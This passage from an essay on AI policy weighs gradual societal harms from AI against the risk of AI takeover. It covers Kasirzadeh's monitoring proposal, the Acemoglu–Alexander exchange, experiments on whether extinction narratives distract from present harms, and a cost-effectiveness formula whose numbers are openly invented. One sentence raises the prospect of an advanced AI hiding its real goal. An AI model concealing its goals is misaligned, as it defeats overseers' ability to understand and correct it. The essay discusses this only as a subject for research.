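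An energy regulator might report that several power companies had failed because of the same AI tool, while a financial regulator reported that banks used it too. Neither would need to prove that the tool was about to destroy civilisation. A network for sharing such reports could have quickly checked whether the outages of November 2026 had a common cause. This might have prevented some of the conspiracy theories, even if the check found no common cause.

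The proposal is more convincing for infrastructure than for politics. Regulators can count power failures and find out which software was involved. An official body that tracked public distrust would have more trouble separating AI's effect from that of a recession or an unpopular government. People might also reasonably distrust a government that monitored political opinion for signs of danger. Independent researchers could do some of this monitoring instead, if platforms gave them data.

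Kasirzadeh's network would detect problems, but somebody would still need the power to act on its warnings. Bank regulators can order a bank to hold more capital, but it is less clear what an AI regulator should order if twenty products, each harmless enough by itself, seemed to be making society more fragile. Better monitoring would be worthwhile even if gradual harm could cause only a recoverable catastrophe, so the case for it doesn't depend on calling that harm existential.

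### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some people want to change the subject from extinction to harm that AI is already doing. In a *Washington Post* column in 2021, Acemoglu wrote that we should fear AI "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now" — 

a warning about lost jobs, damage to democracy, and surveillance by companies and governments. He concluded that people should recognise these costs and stop worrying about an evil superintelligence.

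Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harm is no evidence against later danger. Climate change already contributes to wildfires, for example, but that doesn't show that it won't cause famines by 2100. Alexander also pointed out that the evidence for present harm was thin. One of Acemoglu's own papers found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

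Alexander is right about the logic. His point about jobs is weaker now, because employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers, though it's still unclear how much of this is due to AI. He also argued that electricity and printing helped propagandists and oppressive governments too, whereas a superintelligence would be a new kind of actor that people only partly control. That is a good reason to study takeover separately, but it doesn't reduce the harm people do with AI.

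Acemoglu's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about attention. If worrying about superintelligence leaves politicians with less time for unemployment and surveillance, it could do harm even if the danger is real. Whittaker has called the takeover scenario a "ghost story" that people use to hijack attention from the problems regulation should solve. Researchers have partly tested whether such worries divert attention.

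*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

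This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. But survey respondents can worry about many risks at once, while legislatures with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose between them. The experiments also measured people's opinions soon after reading, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

Concern about extinction from AI suddenly became common in 2023, and government actions that year provide some evidence about whether it crowded out attention to other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The following month, Britain held an international summit on AI safety where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.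 The organisers said that other international forums were already dealing with harms such as bias and misinformation. The summit is some evidence of crowding out, but governments also have good reason to reserve an international summit for international dangers, which weakens that evidence.

Public interest in present harms did not obviously fall either. People searched Google for leading critics of those harms, such as Gebru and Whittaker, about as often as before, or more often, during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023. In a simple statistical model of the search data, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk went with a 0.3 rise in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a 0.3 fall in interest in copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The critics also gained Twitter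 followers faster than before.

Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to organisations in this field in 2023, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT's release, and interest in present harms might have grown more if nobody had talked about extinction.

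Environmental politics is a less reassuring comparison. Some people who work on habitat loss complain that climate change gets all the attention, and they may be right. But most environmentalists think both problems are real, so they have less reason to argue about whether one distracts from the other. In AI, many people who worry about present harms think a takeover is fantasy, so they see any time spent on it as wasted. Most of that argument is about how likely a takeover is, which evidence about headlines won't settle.

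More recent decisions also provide mixed evidence. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that requires safeguards for children and for users who express suicidal thoughts. California could evidently address both catastrophic risks and present harms. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it gave more attention to models that might improve or copy themselves. That looks like one concern replacing another, although OpenAI continued to work on persuasion elsewhere.

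Some research can also help with both kinds of concern. Alexander suggests that methods for understanding how an algorithm makes parole decisions could help researchers find out whether a more advanced system is hiding its real goal. Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about research on how models work, which began partly as a way to make ordinary systems fairer and is now also useful to people who worry about takeover. A funder who insisted on classifying each project as either present harms or existential risk might overlook such research.

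### Where more effort would do the most good

Even a real existential risk factor can be a poor place to put more effort. If thousands of capable people already work on it, one more may make little difference, and some problems hardly change however many people work on them. A rough formula includes both considerations:

benefit of one more unit of effort = risk × share of the risk removed by doubling the effort ÷ existing effort

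The table gives an example with invented numbers, assuming that doubling the effort would remove a tenth of the risk in each case.

| Work | Existential risk at stake | Existing effort | Average benefit of each extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | 10 percentage points | 100 units | 0.01 points |
| Reducing political hostility in general | 0.2 points | 10,000 units | 0.000002 points |
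| Keeping nuclear weapons secure in a civil war | 0.05 points | 1 unit | 0.005 points |

In this example, the risk from political hostility is fifty times smaller than the risk from takeover, but an extra unit of effort does 5,000 times less good there because so many people already work on it. The risk from poor nuclear security in a civil war is smaller still, but hardly anyone works on it, so an extra unit of effort does half as much good as it would in preventing takeover. Someone who accepts that AI-driven unrest is a risk factor should therefore ask which part of the problem is both dangerous and neglected, rather than assume that it is polarisation.

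This reasoning supports a position that some people in effective altruism hold. They accept that near-term harms from AI raise existential risk, mainly by making it harder for societies to deal with more advanced AI, but they expect direct work on advanced AI to do more good. Reducing the near-term harms would require working out which regulations would help and then getting them passed, despite opposition from companies and competition with other causes for politicians' time. Work on the political effects of AI may be neglected compared with the most prominent political issues, but it is probably not more neglected than work on preventing a takeover.

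That position depends on facts that could change. Direct work on takeover has attracted far more money and people since 2020, so an extra researcher may add less than before. The work could also prove much harder than expected. If a hostile or distracted legislature refused to adopt safety rules that researchers had already worked out, making the legislature work better might help more than further technical research.

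The best argument on the other side is that stable, competent institutions help with many dangers at once. Ord estimated in 2020 that total existential risk was about 16.7 per cent, of which 10 percentage points came from unaligned AI. If better institutions reduced every risk by 1 per cent of its size, the total would fall by about 0.17 percentage points. Work on AI takeover alone would have to cut that risk by 1.7 per cent to achieve the same reduction. Even someone who thought takeover was impossible would have a reason to improve institutions, because better institutions would also reduce the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Improving them is therefore attractive to anyone who isn't sure which danger is largest.

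It's much harder to say how anyone could achieve even that 1 per cent. Experiments with social media ranking have reversed only a small part of the growth in American polarisation, and people have been trying to improve governments for a very long time. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, a programme that takes decades to rebuild public trust may come too late to affect it. A stable government can also be oppressive, and a more capable state might use its strength to develop dangerous AI faster.

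Voters who don't care about existential risk may still back institutional reforms such as honest elections or better emergency planning, so a small group concerned about humanity's future could sometimes steer a large political effort in a useful direction. Securing nuclear command systems against a coup or making sure a divided government can still respond to a pandemic would be valuable even if AI never caused a civil war.

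Kasirzadeh argues that researchers should give as much attention to how social harms build up as to superintelligence. Her argument that gradual collapse is plausible is a reason for at least a few people to estimate how large the danger is and look for neglected ways to reduce it. That work would need few researchers, and it could show whether more should move from direct work on AI takeover. But plausibility alone doesn't justify an equal split, because an extra researcher might do much more good on one problem than the other.
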